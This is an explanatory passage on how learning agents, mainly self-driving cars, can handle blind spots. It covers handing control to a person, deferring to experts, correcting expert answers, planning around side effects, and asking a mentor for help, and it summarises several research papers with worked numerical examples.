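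Suppose staying in lane beside an ambulance is worth −40. Moving right and then stopping is worth −1, but moving right and then driving on is worth −60, because the car is now in the ambulance's way. The oracle correctly says to move right. If the agent moves right but then drives on because it sees nothing unusual, it loses more than if it had not asked. It should either keep asking until the ambulance has passed or hand over control for the whole encounter.

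### Handing over control

The 2019 method by Ramakrishnan and colleagues decides at each step whether the agent or a person should act. Unlike the oracle in the 2020 experiments, the person has blind spots too. The person recognizes ambulances but has driven mainly on roads without large vehicles. One model estimates the probability that the current state is a blind spot for the agent, p_a, and another does the same for the person, p_h. The agent acts if

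p_a ≤ p_h,

and otherwise the person does.

The labels for the person's blind spots come from the simulator. A program that has learned to imitate the person predicts what they would do in each simulated state. The agent's policy is assumed to be optimal in the simulator, so its Q-values show how much expected reward the person's action would lose. If the loss is above a threshold, the program labels the state a blind spot for the person.

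Simulated data are plentiful and demonstrations are scarce, so training on the raw mixture would make the person's blind spots look far too common. The researchers first estimate the real proportions. Let h be the share of the simulator data that the program labels as blind spots for the person, and a the share of the demonstrations that it labels as blind spots for the agent. If no state is a blind spot for both, the share of the real world where either can act safely is

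N = 1 / [1 + h/(1 − h) + a/(1 − a)].

If h and a are both one third, N is one half, and the agent's and the person's blind spots each make up a quarter of the real world.

The researchers tested the rule in Catcher and on a simulated highway with trucks and ambulances. In Catcher, small red fruits were the person's blind spots and large blue ones were the agent's. A simulated policy stood in for the person in both tasks. For comparison, the researchers trained a controller by trial and error in the real-world version of each task to choose who should act in each state. The handover rule earned almost as much reward as this controller in Catcher and a similar amount on the highway. The agent or the person alone earned much less.

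The handover rule also gave the agent more control than the trained controller did. This helped when the simulated person made random mistakes as well as having blind spots. All rewards fell, but the rule did better than even the trained controller, which had learned with a person who made no random mistakes.

On the highway, rewards fell as the agent's blind spots became more common. Sometimes so many ambulances were nearby that neither the agent nor the person had a safe action. Correctly predicting a blind spot doesn't help then, and neither does a good rule for choosing whether the agent or the person acts.

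Ramakrishnan and colleagues explicitly leave out states that are blind spots for both the agent and the human, such as an ambulance and a truck side by side. If p_a is 0.90 and p_h is 0.95, the rule lets the agent drive on, although both would probably make a mistake. An obvious addition would be a third option, such as slowing down when both probabilities are high.

The rule also leaves out how serious each mistake would be. Suppose p_a is 0.1 for an error with a loss of 100, and p_h is 0.2 for one with a loss of 1. If every encounter with these blind spots leads to the error, the expected losses are 10 for the agent and 0.2 for the person, yet the agent keeps control. The rule can also switch control at every step, which no real driver could keep up with. The researchers mention limiting the number of handovers as an alternative.

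### Learning to defer

Researchers who work on classifiers call a similar choice learning to defer. A model predicts a label, and a selector decides for each case whether to use that prediction or an expert's. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, describe the usual way of scoring this. A wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and consulting the expert adds a fee, δ. The selector should therefore defer when

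P(model is wrong) > P(expert is wrong) + δ.

If the expert is never wrong, this rule is the same as the asking rule above with the loss per error set to 1. It resembles the handover rule when there is no fee, but it compares chances of error instead of blind-spot probabilities.

Deferral selects either the model's decision or the expert's, so it cannot combine what the two observe. Pugnana and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features and four labels, one for each combination. The model receives only the first feature and the expert only the second. Each can rule out two labels but has to guess between the other two, so each is right half the time, and no way of choosing between them can raise the accuracy above 50%. If the expert instead reports the second feature, a model that combines both features is right every time.

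They cite a medical case with the same structure. Physicians judging acute gastrointestinal bleeding may consider whether the patient takes anticoagulants, which the standard nine-variable risk score leaves out. For a program that uses only those nine variables, anticoagulant use is an unobserved feature, which a doctor could supply without taking over the whole diagnosis.

A passenger who hears a siren could make up for a car's missing sensor by telling the car that an ambulance is coming, while the car works out which lane is free. But an agent trained in a simulator without ambulances has never learned what to do with this information. Its designers would have to add the passenger's report to its input and retrain it in a simulator with ambulances.

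Pugnana and colleagues tested the idea on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three physicians. The task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. When the simulated expert gave only a verdict, asking for information worked no better than ordinary deferral. When the expert instead gave the share of physicians who had seen each condition, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral. That gain came when the system consulted the expert in 90% of cases, and the expert and model together beat either one alone only at 95% or more, so the detailed answers didn't save much of the expert's time.

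They also derive the best rule for consulting an expert with limited time. If the expert can answer at most a fraction β of cases, the system should ask about those where it expects the answer to reduce the loss most. For a driving agent, that could mean asking about large white vehicles near a hospital before those on a quiet country road.

### Correcting the answer

An answer can also be useful when it is wrong, provided that the error is predictable. A weather model may follow daily changes well but always forecast temperatures that are too high. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, let a system learn to correct such answers. If its own prediction is h and the expert's is M, the final prediction is

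M + Δ(M − h),

where Δ is a correction function that the system chooses before it pays for the answer. The system asks when it expects the corrected answer to reduce the loss by more than the fee.

The system has to learn the correction and the value of asking at the same time. Its early corrections are poor, so a useful expert looks worse than it is. If the system stops asking for this reason, it never gets the answers it needs to improve the correction. The researchers therefore add a bonus for experts whose value is still uncertain, which makes the system ask more often at first.

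They compared their method with seven others on one synthetic dataset and three based on real temperature or weather records. On each dataset, its total cost, including fees, was 2% to 7% lower than the best competitor's. On one weather dataset, it went from asking in 96% of cases to asking in 0.1% as the fee rose fiftyfold. At that higher fee, its advantage over the best competitor was only 0.2%.

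A driving agent might use this approach to correct for a supervisor who always brakes too early. But the method assumes that the system learns the true outcome every time and that asking doesn't affect that outcome. A car that asks and then pulls over may never find out whether driving on would have been fine. Correction also can't restore a distinction that the supervisor's answer doesn't contain. If the supervisor gives the same answer for vans and for one kind of ambulance, and the agent's own input is the same for both, the corrected answer will be the same too.

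### Steering clear

Waiting until the agent reaches a blind spot can be too late. In an earlier example, slowing down a few seconds before meeting an ambulance had a value of −1, but once the ambulance was close, the best remaining action had a value of −80. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 meters in the five seconds a person might take to answer a question. The agent may have no warning at that distance, because its next action is still acceptable. The agent trained on reviewed demonstrations had this problem in Flappy Bird.

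To act earlier, the agent has to predict where its actions will lead and include the expected loss there in its plan. Suppose the direct road past a hospital saves time worth 3 but has a 10% chance of an encounter with a large white vehicle. Half of these vehicles near the hospital are ambulances, so the old policy would lose 50 on average per encounter. The expected loss of 5 outweighs the time saved, so the agent should take the detour. If the agent could ask a reliable person who would answer in time, with a penalty of 1 for asking, the direct road would have an expected loss of only 0.1 and would be the better choice.

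*Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) presents the planning method mentioned earlier, in which an agent reduces a learned penalty for side effects without giving up more than a set amount of its task reward. The user usually chooses this amount, called the slack.

In their driving task, a move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, and the penalty for a splash is 10 if pedestrians are nearby and 5 otherwise. Suppose a trip of ten moves crosses three puddles, and ignore discounting. The trip costs 10 at high speed and 13 if the car slows down for every puddle, so a slack of 3 is enough to avoid all splashes. With a slack of 1, the car can slow down once, and it should do so at a puddle near pedestrians.

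The planner can find the smallest sufficient slack by solving the task twice, the second time without the harmful actions. The slack it needs is the difference between the two returns, which is 3 here. If it can't complete the task without a harmful action, no amount of slack is enough. The user may also find the required slack too high. For example, someone might accept a dirty rug if a robot would otherwise take ten times as long to move a box.

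How the planner enforces the limit also matters. In the general method from the 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the planner may choose an action only if its value is within (1 − γ) times the slack of the best action's value. This keeps the total loss within the slack, but the rule is very cautious. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 3, the limit is 0.15 per step, while slowing down for one puddle loses 1. The car would need a slack of 20 to be able to slow down at all under this rule.

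Saisubramanian and colleagues propose using the expected penalty when one observation covers several real states. The agent can then avoid streets where that penalty is high, though it still can't tell an ambulance from a van when it meets one. The researchers also restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, because the task comes first. The agent would block an ambulance if avoiding it required more than the allowed slack. For dangerous blind spots, limiting the risk first and then doing the task as well as possible would make more sense.

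People can also change the environment instead of the agent. In the version Saisubramanian and colleagues studied, the agent shares examples of the routes it would take. A designer works out where these would cause harm and makes small changes to the environment, then the agent plans again. Amazon similarly covered skylights to reduce glare and redirected the air conditioning to help its warehouse robots with their main task.

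This approach doesn't require the agent to have a good state representation, so it could help with unobserved features. The driving agent observes color, so if a city painted all its ambulances a shade of yellow that no van had, the agent could tell them apart from white vans and would need to ask only about yellow vehicles. But a warehouse owner can rearrange a warehouse much more easily than a car maker can have a city's ambulances repainted.

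### Guarantees for agents that ask

Most guarantees for learning algorithms assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and learn from the results. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of all the payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. If that chance is 99.9% in each round, it falls to about 37% over 1,000 rounds. The agent can reduce the risk by asking a mentor, but only a limited number of times.

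"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper also gives an algorithm for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes weren't catastrophic. In those cases, the algorithm's rate of asking and its shortfall from the mentor's performance both approach zero over time.

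Whether this result can help with a blind spot depends on the missing feature. If the agent senses flashing lights but has ignored them, it could learn from the mentor's answers to pull over when it sees them, and eventually stop asking. If nothing in its input distinguishes an ambulance from a van, it can't learn to match the mentor, however many answers it gets. It has to keep asking about large white vehicles, or it will sometimes be wrong.

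### When the helper is a person

An agent that keeps asking can create a lot of work for the people who answer. Suppose each car in a fleet of 200 meets a large white vehicle every ten minutes and asks a person about it each time. The fleet then sends 20 questions a minute, and if each answer takes 30 seconds, ten people have to answer questions constantly. If one in 200 of these vehicles is an ambulance, only six of the 1,200 questions each hour are about ambulances.

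People tend to miss things in this kind of work. In the experiment with blood images described earlier, students missed about half of the rare cancerous cells. If the people answering the cars' questions also missed half of the ambulances, asking would reduce the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.25 per encounter, so a question would be worth only half as much. An agent that asks about too many harmless vehicles may therefore take up people's time and make their answers less reliable.

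How much a question burdens someone also depends on what else they are doing. Pugnana and colleagues point out that emergency physicians are already interrupted often and have a high workload, so a system that helps them has to choose its questions carefully. But asking too rarely is also risky. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a car with a lane-keeping system that swerved left and right to find its position and rarely prompted the driver to take over. On curvy or hilly roads, this could startle the driver or cause panic.

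While the agent waits for an answer, it needs a safe default action. The Waymo car in Austin stopped for the school bus before it contacted a remote assistant, so the delay did no harm, although the assistant's answer was wrong. Stopping in the fast lane of a highway to ask about an ambulance would be dangerous, so the agent has to ask earlier or slow down gradually while it waits.

The person also has to understand the question. An agent that describes vehicles only by distance, speed, size and color has no way to say that one is an ambulance, and a list of those values would mean little to a remote assistant. A camera image would probably work better if it shows the flashing lights. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that agents and people communicate in terms of objects or a simple formal language. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, how agents should describe states and actions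 when asking people for feedback is largely an open problem.
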